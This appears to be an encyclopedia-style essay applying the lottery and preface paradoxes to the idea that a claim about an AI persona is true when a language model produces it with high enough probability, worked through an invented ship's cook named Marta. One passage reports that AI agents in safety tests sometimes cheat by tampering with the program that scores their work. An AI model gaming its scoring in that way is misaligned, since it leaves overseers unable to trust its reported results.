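# When Likely Claims About an AI Persona Cannot All Be True: The Lottery Paradox and Truth by Probability Threshold

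## AI personas and the idea that high probability makes a claim true

In work on artificial intelligence, a persona is the character that a language model presents in a conversation, such as a commercial chatbot's polite default assistant or an invented pirate. Whoever sets up a persona usually writes a short description that leaves nearly everything open. The model fills the gaps as the conversation goes on and may fill them differently next time, so it is hard to say what is true of the character. One simple answer counts a claim about the persona as true if the model is likely enough to produce text in which the claim holds. But claims can each be very likely and still not all be true, a problem that the philosopher Henry Kyburg raised about belief and lottery tickets.

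### From a context to a completion

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text, the context, and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the context "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network first scores each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax then raises the number e to each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving the probabilities 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

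A program produces text by sampling. It draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end, and the text it has generated is one completion. The probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If "all" has probability 0.44, and "the" has probability 0.77 after "all", then "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, picture the possibilities as a branching tree in which each completion is a single path.

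The person running the model also chooses a temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.1 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.95, and a temperature of 100 brings all four words close to 0.25 each. So a probability for a model's output means little without the temperature. What follows assumes that the model and its settings stay fixed.

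### Marta, and the threshold

Suppose someone gives a model this description: "You are Marta, a cook on a cargo ship. You have spent twenty years at sea, you run a strict galley, and you like bad jokes." The software places this text before the user's messages, so it is part of every context in the conversation. The description includes Marta's job and her years at sea, but not her birthplace. When a user asks where she was born, Marta answers Gdańsk in one completion, Trieste in another, and Valparaíso in a third. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose there are ten port towns she might name, each in one completion out of ten.

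The even spread is a convenient idealisation, since real models rarely distribute their answers so evenly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions tend to collapse onto a single output, and that changing the temperature or the prompt does not fix this. A real model might well say that Marta comes from Gdańsk nineteen times in twenty.

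For any claim A about Marta, let P(A) be the probability that a completion of the given context c makes A true. It is the sum of the probabilities of all the completions y in which A holds:

P(A) = Σ P(y | c), over every completion y that makes A true.

The sum matters because one fact can be worded in many ways. Marta may just name the town, call herself a Gdańsk girl, or complain about the winters on the Motława, and each completion adds a small probability to the total for Gdańsk. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) define the probability of an outcome in the same way in *Sample What You Say*, using a parsing program to identify the outcome in each response. Their outcomes are things like coin flips and numbers. For facts about a character, we must also count only completions that settle the claim, either because the user asks or because the text runs long enough. A completion that never touches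 on Marta's birth makes no claim about it true.

Under threshold truth, a claim A is true of the persona in context c if P(A) is at least t, and otherwise it is not true, where t is a fixed number above one half and below 1. Suppose t is 0.9. Then "Marta is a cook" is true. "Marta was born in Gdańsk" has probability 0.1, so it is not true, while "Marta was not born in Gdańsk" has probability exactly 0.9, so it is. Because t is above one half, a claim and its denial cannot both be true, since their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. But it is possible that neither is true. If six of the ten towns are in Europe, neither "Marta was born in Europe" nor its denial reaches 0.9, so neither is true.

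### Why anyone would want such a rule

Little has been written specifically about threshold truth for personas, so the case for it has to draw on work with other aims. I think the best argument, at least from a working engineer's point of view, starts from how sampling behaves.

Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, almost any claim about Marta fails in some completion. She is an admiral in some completions, and in others she breaks off to recite a recipe in computer code. Jurafsky and Martin point out that rare, odd tokens are individually improbable but together probable enough to produce weird sentences fairly often. If a claim had to hold in every completion to be true, almost nothing would be true of Marta. A probability threshold avoids this by counting a claim as true even if it fails in some completions, as long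 as their total probability is small enough.

The rule also covers claims that the persona's description doesn't mention. Marta's prompt says nothing about gutting fish, but she can do it in nearly every completion where the matter comes up, and most people would agree that she can. Some designers of role-playing systems are stricter. *MOA* (2025), a paper on training such systems, uses a scoring guide that gives two points out of five to a persona that confidently answers a question about an attribute missing from its description. This is a sensible way to discourage invention, but if we used it to decide what is true of a character, almost nothing would be true of Marta beyond her trade and her temper.

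The idea is also attractive in practice because anyone with access to a model can estimate P(A). Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, treat a single response as one draw of a random variable. They fix the prompt and settings, run the task N times with no memory between runs, group answers that mean the same thing, and divide each group's count by N. The method needs only the responses, so it works on commercial models whose inner workings are secret.

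Estimating probabilities from repeated runs has limits that matter for a rule with a sharp cut-off. Suppose a claim about Marta holds in 184 of 200 runs. The estimate is 0.92, with a standard error of about 0.02, so the true probability could easily be below 0.9. Rare answers may also be missed entirely. If a town has a 1% chance of being named in each run, there is more than a one-in-three chance that it never appears in 100 runs. Someone also has to decide which answers mean the same thing, which Garcia-Lorite and Merino did by hand and list as a separate source of uncertainty.

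Finally, the rule resembles how people describe personas. A person who calls Marta gruff means that she is gruff most of the time, so one cheerful reply does not refute the description. In the survey in *Beyond One Output* (2026), participants saw twenty outputs from a model and were asked what fraction mentioned a given trait and which short description best matched the majority. Those are natural questions about a collection of outputs, but they do not establish that people use a fixed threshold, or what it would be, so this is the weakest of the reasons.

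### What kind of thing a persona is

All this treats Marta as something spread over many completions, which is roughly how Shanahan and colleagues described personas in 2023. They suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a role, so that people could talk about its beliefs and wishes without implying that the network has human ones. They also thought the comparison with an actor was misleading in one respect, because an actor studies a definite part in advance, whereas the model starts with a range of characters that fit the context and narrows it as the conversation proceeds.

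They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A user tells a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions, gives up, and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if the model had fixed its choice at the start. Marta's birthplace is likewise not fixed until she mentions it. Shanahan and colleagues noted that this is easy to avoid by having the model write its choice in a hidden monologue, which makes the choice part of the context.

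Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models before developers train them to be assistants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to the assistants that people now use. In their account, a model first learns to imitate many different characters from its training text. Later training works like evidence about one of them, the Assistant, raising the probability of a character who would have given the rewarded answers and lowering the probability of one who would not have. In the formal statement of the persona selection model, the result is still a distribution over Assistant personas, and both chance and context affect which of them appears in a given conversation. So questions about P(A) still arise even for the default assistant, which is described far more fully than Marta. *The Assistant Axis* supports part of this picture with measurements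 inside several models. It identifies a direction in their internal activity that tracks how far a model is operating as its default assistant, and shows that movement away from the default predicts uncharacteristic behaviour.

Other philosophers locate the character in a single conversation. Jonathan Birch regards the lasting companion in a chat as an illusion, because each reply is processed separately and may come from a different data centre. Keeling and Street (2026) reply in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that the character was never inside any one copy of the model. They argue that it emerges between user and model, and that it is real because crediting it with beliefs and desires predicts the conversation better than any tractable description of the hardware does. They contrast it with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends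 in the film *Cast Away*. Two people guessing at Wilson's moods would have nothing to check their guesses against, whereas a chatbot character's replies provide a check. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, likewise links what people talk to with the memory of a particular conversation.

These views have different implications for threshold truth. If a persona is a distribution, P(A) describes it directly. If each conversation has its own Marta, then the Marta who has just said "Trieste" simply comes from Trieste, and the figure of one in ten describes the range of Martas that the prompt could have produced. A defender of the rule can accept this and say that the rule concerns Marta as the prompt specifies her, before any particular conversation adds details.

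### Whose probability, and from which runs

The model's probability of producing an answer differs from a person's credence, which is how confident that person is in a claim. Marks and colleagues, for example, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, a text in which a user flips a coin to choose its next task. Heads meant a harmless exercise about dice, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water. The text broke off just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. A reader who took the coin to be fair would have a credence of one half in heads, and the 88% would give them no reason to change it, because it measures what the model tends to write rather than how the coin tends to land.

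Once Marta answers "Gdańsk", the user becomes nearly certain that this Marta comes from there. The probability computed from the longer context, which now includes her answer, is probably high too, but the probability computed from the original prompt is still 0.1.

A user also cannot find P(A) by asking the model for the odds. Arabi and colleagues told a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to flip a coin with a 0.005 probability of heads. The model assigned heads a probability of 0.678, even though in tests on five common families of distribution it identified the one it had to sample from at least 90% of the time. Larger models without special training were no better at sampling.

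One way to measure the probabilities of several claims is to judge them all against the same completion. The model writes out Marta's life, or answers every question in one conversation, and the investigator checks each claim against that text. Repeating this many times gives joint probabilities, where P(A and B) is the share of completions in which A and B both hold. As long as every completion gives Marta exactly one birthplace, the shares for the ten towns add up to 1.

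The other way is to use separate runs. Each run is a fresh conversation from the same starting context and contains one question, such as "Were you born in Gdańsk?" or "Were you born in Trieste?" This has the advantage that no answer can influence another. But the question itself becomes part of the context, so the two figures come from different contexts, and sampling doesn't guarantee that they will be consistent. A model that plays Marta as agreeable might have her say yes to each town in three runs out of ten. The two procedures can therefore give different results, as Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* when they asked models about numbers the models had supposedly picked. P(A), as defined above, corresponds to the first procedure because it concerns what holds within a completion.

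## How claims that are each likely can fail together

Henry Kyburg published the lottery paradox in 1961 as a puzzle about belief. Suppose a person may accept a claim, and reason as if it were settled, once its probability reaches 0.99. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, ticket 1 has a 0.99 chance of losing, so the person accepts that it will lose. The same reasoning applies to every other ticket. The person therefore accepts that each ticket will lose and also that one of them will win, but these 101 claims cannot all be true.

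The paradox arises at any threshold below 1 if the lottery is large enough. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (Kyburg, 2013) gives the general rule that 1/ε tickets, rounded up, are enough for a threshold of 1 − ε. For a threshold of 0.999999, that is a million tickets.

Douven, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, the introduction to a collection of essays on the paradox, identifies three principles that clash:

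- High probability suffices. It is rational to believe a claim if it is rational to have a credence in it above some threshold short of 1.
- Closure under conjunction. If it is rational to believe A and rational to believe B, it is rational to believe "A and B".
- No contradictions. It is never rational to believe an explicit contradiction.

The high probability principle gives us a hundred separate beliefs, each that a particular ticket will lose. Closure combines them into the belief that every ticket will lose, then combines that with the belief that some ticket will win, which produces an explicit contradiction. Very few philosophers are willing to believe contradictions, so the dispute is mostly about high probability and closure.

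### Marta's ten towns

Marta's birthplace is equally likely to be any of ten towns, like the winning ticket in a ten-ticket lottery. "Marta was not born in Gdańsk" has probability 0.9, as does the same denial for each of the other nine towns, so with t at 0.9 all ten denials are true. "Marta was born in one of the ten towns" has probability 1, so it is also true. If truth is closed under conjunction, then it is true that Marta was born in none of the ten towns and also in one of them.

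The eleven truths are odd even if no one joins them with "and", because no completion fits them all. A completion where Marta says "Gdańsk" fits ten of them but contradicts "Marta was not born in Gdańsk". Every other completion also contradicts one of them. A novelist who followed the list could not write a scene in which Marta says where she was born.

Kyburg was writing about belief, and the problem is worse in one respect for personas. When a ticket wins the lottery, one of the person's hundred beliefs turns out to be false, but they can say that they never expected to be right every time. A defender of threshold truth can't say this about Marta. Under that rule, a claim is true because it passes the test, so none of the eleven claims is a mistake.

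How often this contradiction arises in practice depends on how evenly a model spreads its answers. All the denials count as true only if no town has a probability above 1 − t. If the model has Marta say "Gdańsk" nineteen times in twenty, then "Marta was born in Gdańsk" is true, its denial is not, and the contradiction disappears. Instruction-trained models tend to concentrate on one answer, which gives threshold truth some protection, but the contradiction can still arise when an answer has many parts. Suppose a user asks for the eight-digit number on Marta's seaman's book, and the model gives the most likely digit at each place a probability of 0.7. The most likely number then has a probability of only 0.7⁸, or about 0.06, so the denial of every possible number counts as true even though Marta has a number.

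Closure fails well before the claims contradict each other outright. Pawitan (2022), in *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories*, points out that in a 100-ticket lottery the probability that k given tickets all lose is (100 − k)/100, which falls linearly to zero as k increases. For Marta's towns the probability is (10 − k)/10. "Born in neither Gdańsk nor Trieste" therefore has probability 0.8 and misses the threshold, although each half passes on its own.

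### The preface paradox

David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, is a milder case. An author has checked every statement in a book and believes each one. The author also knows that long books nearly always contain a mistake, and says so in the preface. Unlike the claims about lottery tickets, the statements in the book could all be true together, but this is unlikely. Kyburg gives an example from science. We can be sure that each measurement is accurate to within three standard deviations, and equally sure that a thousand measurements will include at least one that is not. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance of at least one miss is about 93%.

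Suppose Marta has fifty traits, such as being gruff, hating waste and humming while she works, and each holds in 98% of completions, independently of the others. With a threshold of 0.9, each of the fifty claims about her counts as true. But the probability that all fifty traits hold in the same completion is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, so a description that combines them all is wrong nearly two times out of three. A conjunction of five traits still passes the threshold, with a probability of 0.904, but adding a sixth lowers the probability to 0.886.

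Silva's encyclopedia entry *The Lockean Thesis* splits the principle about high probability into two claims, that high probability is enough for rational belief and that it is necessary. The lottery challenges the first claim, because the trouble starts when high probability is enough for believing that each ticket will lose. The preface can challenge the second. Someone who believes each statement in the book, and accepts closure, must believe that the whole book is free of error, which is improbable. In Marta's case, closure would make "she has all fifty traits" true at a probability of 0.36, which violates the rule that a claim with a probability below t is not true.

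With enough traits, the mild case becomes the severe one. At 114 independent traits, the probability that Marta has all of them drops just below 0.1, so the claim "Marta lacks at least one of these traits" passes the threshold, as do the 114 claims that she has each one.

### How far the joint probability can move

The individual probabilities do not determine how often several claims hold together, but they do set limits. For claims A₁ to Aₙ:

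max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − P(Aᵢ))) ≤ P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) ≤ the smallest P(Aᵢ)

The upper limit on the conjunction's probability is the probability of its least likely claim, because any completion that makes all the claims true makes that one true. For the lower limit, let the shortfall of Aᵢ be 1 − P(Aᵢ), the probability of the completions in which it fails. The conjunction fails only where at least one claim fails, so its probability of failing is at most the sum of the shortfalls. It is smaller than the sum if some completions make several claims fail, because the sum counts those completions more than once. Kyburg proves the lower limit for claims that each have a probability of at least 1 − ε, showing that any k of them hold together with probability at least 1 − kε, whether or not they are independent. With a threshold of 0.9, deriving a contradiction therefore takes at least ten true claims,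 which is the number of denials about Marta's birthplace.

The joint probability can fall anywhere between the limits, depending on whether the claims tend to fail in the same completions. The table shows this for traits that each hold in 98% of completions.

| Number of traits | No two ever fail together | Traits are independent | All fail in the same completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
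| 10 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.98 |

The right-hand column describes a model that plays Marta perfectly except in the 2% of completions where it drops the character and starts writing computer code. All her traits fail together in those completions, so the claim that she has every trait is as likely to be true as the claim that she has any particular one. In the left-hand column, each completion gets at most one trait wrong. With fifty traits, every completion gets exactly one wrong, just as exactly one ticket wins in a fifty-ticket lottery. The lottery paradox is therefore a version of the preface paradox in which no two claims fail together.

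The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes the share of runs in which AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. The share is averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. At that rate, the claim "it will not cheat on this task" has a probability of 0.992, which meets a threshold of 0.99. But if runs were independent, the probability of 100 tasks in a row without cheating would be 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 45%.

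There is good reason to doubt that they are independent. Faisal reports that the 25 scenarios came from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, so many of the runs closely resembled one another. An agent that finds a shortcut in one scenario will probably find it again when that scenario is repeated. In the extreme case, all the cheating happened in a single scenario, where the rate would have to be 20%. If each user then gave the agent 100 tasks from one scenario, and users were spread evenly over the scenarios, 96% would never see it cheat and the other 4% would almost certainly see it cheat many times. The limits above allow the chance of 100 tasks without cheating to be anywhere from 20% to 99.2%, and the average rate alone is not enough to narrow that range.

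### Completions as voters

Under threshold truth, a claim is true if it holds in a large enough share of completions. Suppose the threshold t is 0.6 and we sample three completions. Marta is gruff and superstitious in the first, gruff but not superstitious in the second, and superstitious but not gruff in the third. "Marta is gruff" and "Marta is superstitious" each hold in two of the three completions, so both are true. She has both traits in only one completion, so "Marta is not both gruff and superstitious" also holds in two of the three and is true as well, even though it contradicts the first two claims taken together.

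Courts can run into the same pattern. Suppose a defendant is liable only if he did a certain thing and his contract forbade it. A majority of the judges may find that he did it, and a majority may find that the contract forbade it, while only a minority find both and so hold him liable. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Douven and Romeijn, in *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, show that it matches Kyburg's problem exactly when all possibilities are equally likely. They replace each possible world with a member of parliament who votes yes on exactly the claims that are true in that world. The probability of a claim then equals the share of members who vote for it, and the same holds for a persona if we replace worlds with completions.

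The comparison matters because theorists of voting have spent decades working out which rules can avoid such results. Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, apply their work to the question of how to turn degrees of belief into plain beliefs. They ask for a rule that meets four conditions:

- It works for every coherent assignment of probabilities.
- The resulting beliefs are consistent and complete, where "complete" means that for every claim the person believes either it or its denial.
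- Whether the person believes a claim depends only on the probability of that claim.
- If every probability is already 0 or 1, the rule leaves things as they are.

No rule meets all four conditions, except where the claims are so few and simple that the problem hardly arises. The proof turns any such rule into a voting rule by treating the share of voters who accept a claim as its probability. That share depends only on how many voters accept the claim, so the voting rule must treat all voters alike. But a theorem related to Kenneth Arrow's theorem on elections shows that any voting rule meeting the corresponding conditions copies the opinions of one fixed voter, which a rule that treats all voters alike cannot do.

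A defender of threshold truth can reply that the truths about a persona need not be complete. It seems right that neither "Marta was born in Europe" nor its denial is true, since her description leaves the matter open. Dietrich and List agree that completeness is the most natural condition to drop. They replace it with the requirement that beliefs be consistent and include whatever follows from them, and prove that the only rule left is to believe a claim only if its probability is 1. Using different thresholds for different kinds of claim, say 0.99 for birthplaces and 0.8 for moods, does not avoid this result. Requiring a probability of 1 is close to useless for personas, since it would leave almost nothing true of Marta.

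They also prove a more encouraging result for people who would accept consistency without closure. Take the largest set of claims under discussion that is inconsistent but becomes consistent if we remove any one of them, and let k be its size. Any threshold above (k − 1)/k then guarantees that the accepted claims are consistent. This follows from the lower limit on conjunctions. If k claims are above that threshold, each falls short of probability 1 by less than 1/k, and these shortfalls add up to less than 1, so all k claims must hold in some completion. For the eleven claims about Marta's birthplace, k is 11, so any threshold above about 0.91 guarantees consistency. But k grows with the number of possible values for a detail, and for the number on her seaman's book it would be in the millions.

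Dietrich and List, in *The Relation between Degrees of Belief and Binary Beliefs*, attribute the impossibility to locality, which means judging each claim by its own probability alone. They show that the impossibility remains even if probabilities do not fully determine beliefs. A nontrivial rule can work only if it takes into account how claims bear on one another.

### Why no purely formal test will do

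Many philosophers have tried this, proposing that high probability is enough unless some further condition, a defeater, applies. For John Pollock, roughly, a likely claim is defeated if it belongs to a set of likely claims that is inconsistent but would become consistent if any one of them were removed. This seems to give the right result for Marta, since it rules out all ten denials about her birthplace and apparently nothing else.

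Douven and Williamson's *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox* (2006) shows that Pollock's defeater rules out nearly everything. For example, the claim "Marta can gut a fish" has a probability of 0.98 and seems to have nothing to do with lotteries. For each of the ten towns, we can form a claim like "either Marta can't gut a fish, or she wasn't born in Gdańsk". Each of these claims has a probability of at least 0.9, because its second half alone is that likely. If Marta can gut a fish, the ten claims together imply that she was born in none of the towns, which is impossible. If she can't, all ten are true. The fish claim therefore belongs to an inconsistent set of likely claims and is needed to make it inconsistent, so the defeater applies. The same argument works against any claim that passes the threshold with a probability below 1.

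Their main theorem covers every defeater definable in terms of logic and probability, however clever. We can treat the ten towns as ten equally likely outcomes, and a claim as the set of outcomes in which it is true. A test is purely formal (their word is "structural") if it gives the same verdict on two claims whenever rearranging the outcomes can turn one claim into the other without changing any probabilities. The proof then takes four steps.

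1. Suppose that some claim A passes the test with a probability below 1. Let A be "Marta was born in one of the six European towns". Since A is not certain, at least one outcome makes it false, in this case Valparaíso.
2. Swap Valparaíso and Gdańsk, and leave the other eight towns alone. A turns into a new claim, which is true for Valparaíso and the five remaining European towns, and false for Gdańsk. All the towns are equally likely, so the swap changes no probabilities. The new claim passes too.
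3. Do the same for every town in turn, each time swapping it with Valparaíso. (Swapping Valparaíso with itself just gives A again.) Every claim produced in this way passes, and for each town there is at least one that is false there.
4. By closure under conjunction, it is true that all these claims hold. But there is no town for which they all hold, so a contradiction is true.

The argument doesn't depend on how probable A is, so it applies whether the test uses a threshold of 0.6 or 0.999. It also applies to any formal test, however complicated. If every claim that passes the test is true, and any conjunction of true claims is true, then the test must either accept a contradiction or reject every claim that is less than certain.

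Weakening closure so that we may join two truths only when they are compatible does not help. We can still join nine of the denials about Marta's birthplace, which makes it true that she was born in the tenth town, a claim with probability 0.1. If we leave out a different town, it becomes true that she was born there instead. Douven and Williamson prove that the same thing happens with any formal test that a claim short of certainty can pass, because some claim no more probable than a single outcome comes out true.

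Kyburg considers going through the claims in a fixed order and accepting each likely one unless it conflicts with those already accepted. This gives a consistent list, and the theorem doesn't rule it out because a position in an order is not a formal property. But the last town in the order becomes Marta's birthplace only because it came last.

The most obvious objection to the theorem is that it assumes a finite number of equally likely outcomes, while real models rarely assign equal probabilities. If Gdańsk has a probability of 0.95 and the other towns share the rest, swapping Gdańsk with any other town changes the probabilities. Douven and Williamson reply that a good solution should at least work in the simple cases, and they prove a version for outcomes that are nearly all equally likely. Smith, in *A Generalised Lottery Paradox for Infinite Probability Spaces*, argues that a very similar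 argument works under much weaker assumptions. *The Lottery Paradox Generalized?* argues instead that the theorem is less forceful than Douven and Williamson claim, though it credits them with a precise description of lottery claims for equal-chance lotteries.

The voting comparison answers the objection better for personas. Douven and Romeijn restate the theorem for a parliament in which any two members disagree about something. If a formal voting rule always gives such a parliament a consistent set of opinions that is closed under conjunction, the rule must demand unanimity. An engineer might test claims about Marta on 200 sampled completions, each telling her life at length. Any two completions will differ in some detail, and each counts once, however unevenly the model spreads its probabilities, so the batch is such a parliament. If the engineer's test is formal and applies to every claim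 that can be built from those details with "and" and "not", then accepting a claim that fails in even one of the 200 completions leads to a contradiction.

### The ways out

Douven reports that philosophers are nowhere near a consensus on the lottery paradox. Some of the possible responses for personas come from that debate, and others depend on what we take a claim about a character to mean:

- Keep the threshold and give up closure under conjunction, as Kyburg did. Each denial about Marta's birthplace is true, but nobody may infer that they are all true together.
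- Read each claim as being about what the persona would say if someone asked. "She would deny being from Gdańsk" and "she would deny being from Trieste" can both be true, along with eight more of the kind, if the questions come up in separate conversations.
- Let truth come in degrees, so that a conjunction can be less true than its parts.
- Stop calling such claims true at all, and report only their probabilities, including the joint ones.
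- Replace the fixed threshold with another test, such as a probability of 1, or a probability that stays high as further details come in. The theorem about formal tests also leaves room for tests that draw on something other than logic and probability, such as what the person who wrote the prompt had in mind.
- Apply the rule only to personas whose probabilities happen not to produce a contradiction. Dietrich and List consider the corresponding restriction for belief and find it hard to justify without special pleading.

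## Keeping the threshold and giving up the rule for "and"

Kyburg responded to the lottery paradox by keeping the threshold and giving up closure under conjunction. Someone who follows him will agree that ticket 1 will lose and that ticket 2 will lose, but decline to say that both will. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, recalls Kyburg's pun that people who insist on joining their beliefs in every context suffer from "conjunctivitis".

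According to Lissia's *Cut-off points for the rational believer*, most philosophers who write about the lottery instead give up the link between belief and high probability, though Richard Foley, David Christensen and several others side with Kyburg.

### The Lockean thesis

That link is the Lockean thesis, according to which a rational person believes a claim exactly when their credence in it reaches some threshold between one half and 1. The thesis is named after John Locke, and Foley developed the modern version. Threshold truth has the same form, with truth in place of belief and the model's probability in place of a person's credence, so its defenders can try to use what Kyburg and Foley said.

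Kyburg (2013), in *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning*, explains that accepting a claim means adding it to one's stock of knowledge and using it as a premise. An engineer designing a tool accepts that the steel will bear a certain load, despite a small chance that it won't. Kyburg admits that a person or a machine could in principle accept nothing uncertain and carry every probability through every calculation. But scientists and engineers state most of their results flatly, and he thinks there is probably a good reason for such a widespread habit.

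If acceptance allows a small risk of error, closure lets that risk grow unnoticed. Each of a hundred premises may have only a 1% chance of being false, but a conclusion that depends on all of them may be very unlikely. Closure still gives it the same standing as the premises. Kyburg holds instead that an argument obliges someone to accept its conclusion only if they would also accept the conjunction of its premises. A conclusion that follows in one step from one premise can then be acceptable even when a conclusion at the end of a long chain is not. Kyburg answers no when asked whether ticket 1 will win, but when asked whether two tickets will both lose, he says he doesn't know and gives the probability.

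Foley also defended the remaining inconsistency, arguing that a strategy bound to fall short of perfection can still be the best one available. Suppose someone has to answer ten yes-or-no questions about Marta's birthplace, one for each town, before the conversation that settles it. Answering "no" every time gets nine right, whatever Marta goes on to say. A consistent set of answers, such as "yes" for Gdańsk and "no" for the rest, averages only 8.2, because it gets ten right in one completion out of ten and eight right in the other nine.

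### How many claims can go together

With t at 0.99, each true claim about Marta fails in at most 1% of completions. Any two of them hold together in at least 98% of completions, any ten in at least 90%, and any fifty in at least half. A hundred such claims might never all hold in the same completion, because each could fail in a different 1% of completions.

In *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, Hawthorne and Bovens (1999) follow Foley and use versions of both paradoxes to work out how belief and confidence must be related. People rarely know their own threshold, but their opinions about lotteries reveal it. If someone believes that a given ticket will lose in a lottery with 100 tickets, but doesn't believe it in one with 99, their threshold is above 98/99 and no higher than 99/100.

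The preface provides a second limit. Suppose a person accepts n claims and also accepts that at least one of them is false. The probability that all n claims are true is at least 1 − n(1 − t). Because the person accepts that at least one is false, that probability is also at most 1 − t. Both bounds can hold only if n is at least t/(1 − t), which is 99 when t is 0.99.

Limits like these help with a common worry about inconsistent beliefs, that nobody could argue a person who tolerates them out of anything. With t at 0.99, an inconsistent set of claims that all pass the test must have at least 100 members. If three claims about Marta supposedly passed but cannot all be true, at least one of their probabilities is wrong, provided that all three come from the same completions. So proof by contradiction still works for short arguments.

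Makinson suggests that it is reasonable to tolerate a known inconsistency when the smallest set of claims that produces it is large and removing it would take a lot of work. The book with the modest preface meets both conditions, since its author would have to cut most of it or go on rechecking it for years. But Marta's ten towns are a small set, and Makinson remarks that even Kyburg's lottery would be less convincing with a dozen tickets than with a million. The conflict between the claims about her towns would also be easy to remove, because whoever wrote the prompt could add a sentence that names a town. The defence works better for the whole set of details the prompt leaves open, since nobody could write them all down in advance.

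### What else goes with the rule

Wheeler (2005) objects in *On the structure of rational acceptance* that Hawthorne and Bovens can represent the acceptance of uncertain claims but supply no logic for getting from accepted claims to further acceptable ones. Makinson describes what such a logic can include. Anything that follows from a single accepted claim is acceptable, because it is at least as probable as that claim. We can also safely join an accepted claim to one that is certain. For example, if we accept that Marta was not born in Gdańsk, and it has probability 1 that she was born in one of the ten towns, we can conclude that she was born in one of the other nine.

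But reasoning with "if" runs into the same trouble as reasoning with "and". Lissia shows this by rewriting the lottery paradox as a chain of conditionals, reading "if A, then B" as logicians often do, so that it fails only when A holds and B does not. Consider these two claims about Marta:

- She was not born in Gdańsk.
- If she was not born in Gdańsk, then she was born in neither Gdańsk nor Trieste.

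The first has probability 0.9. The second fails only in the completions where she was born in Trieste, so its probability is also 0.9. If t is 0.9, both are true, but "she was born in neither Gdańsk nor Trieste" has probability 0.8, so it is not true. A defender of threshold truth therefore has to give up modus ponens, the step from A and "if A, then B" to B, as well as the rule for "and". This is a large loss, because almost all reasoning with more than one premise uses at least one of these rules.

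Makinson compromises by keeping conjunction as a "lossy" rule, comparable to the compression of a digital photograph. Each use may lose some probability, but the conjunction falls short of 1 by no more than the sum of the individual claims' shortfalls. With t at 0.9, an engineer could allow a total shortfall of 0.1. Traits that hold in 98% of completions each fall short by 0.02, so any five of them can go into one description of Marta. A single denial about her birthplace takes up the entire 0.1.

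Teng (2012) similarly argues that uncertain acceptance doesn't need the unrestricted rule and is better off without it, and looks for conditions that limit the total error enough to allow restricted forms of the rule. Some other rules are harder to restrict. Makinson points out that adding a condition to a likely claim can reduce its probability to zero in one step. For example, Marta can gut a fish in nearly every completion, but not in those where she has lost the use of her hands.

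### When a long list still passes

Bonzio, Cevolani and Flaminio (2021), in *How to Believe Long Conjunctions of Beliefs*, start from the other end and ask how probable each claim must be for the whole conjunction to pass. For n claims and a threshold r, they show that it is enough if each claim has a probability of at least

s = (n + r − 1)/n.

This works because s falls short of 1 by (1 − r)/n. The n shortfalls then add up to at most 1 − r, which leaves the conjunction with a probability of at least r. Bonzio and colleagues calculate the requirement for several thresholds:

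| Number of claims | Threshold 0.51 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.755 | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| 10 | 0.951 | 0.98 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.9951 | 0.998 | 0.9995 |
| 1,000 | 0.99951 | 0.9998 | 0.99995 |

Even with a threshold barely above one half, a conjunction of a hundred claims needs each claim to be more than 99.5% likely. Bonzio and colleagues call the resulting view, that a rational person believes only what they are nearly certain of, quasi-dogmatism. They don't defend it as a general account of belief, and they concede that anyone who thinks belief should not require certainty may object to requiring near-certainty for much the same reasons.

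For Marta's fifty traits and a threshold of 0.9, the formula requires a probability of 0.998 per trait, which would be hard to check. An engineer who wants to be 95% confident that a trait fails less than 10% of the time needs about 30 runs without a failure. To be equally confident that it fails less than 0.2% of the time, the engineer needs about 1,500, and there are fifty traits to check.

The requirement also depends on how many claims are on the list. As Bonzio and colleagues note, an author who adds a statement to a book raises the requirement for all the others, and some of them may no longer meet it. A book has a fixed number of statements once it goes to press, but Marta's list is never fixed, because a user can always ask her something new.

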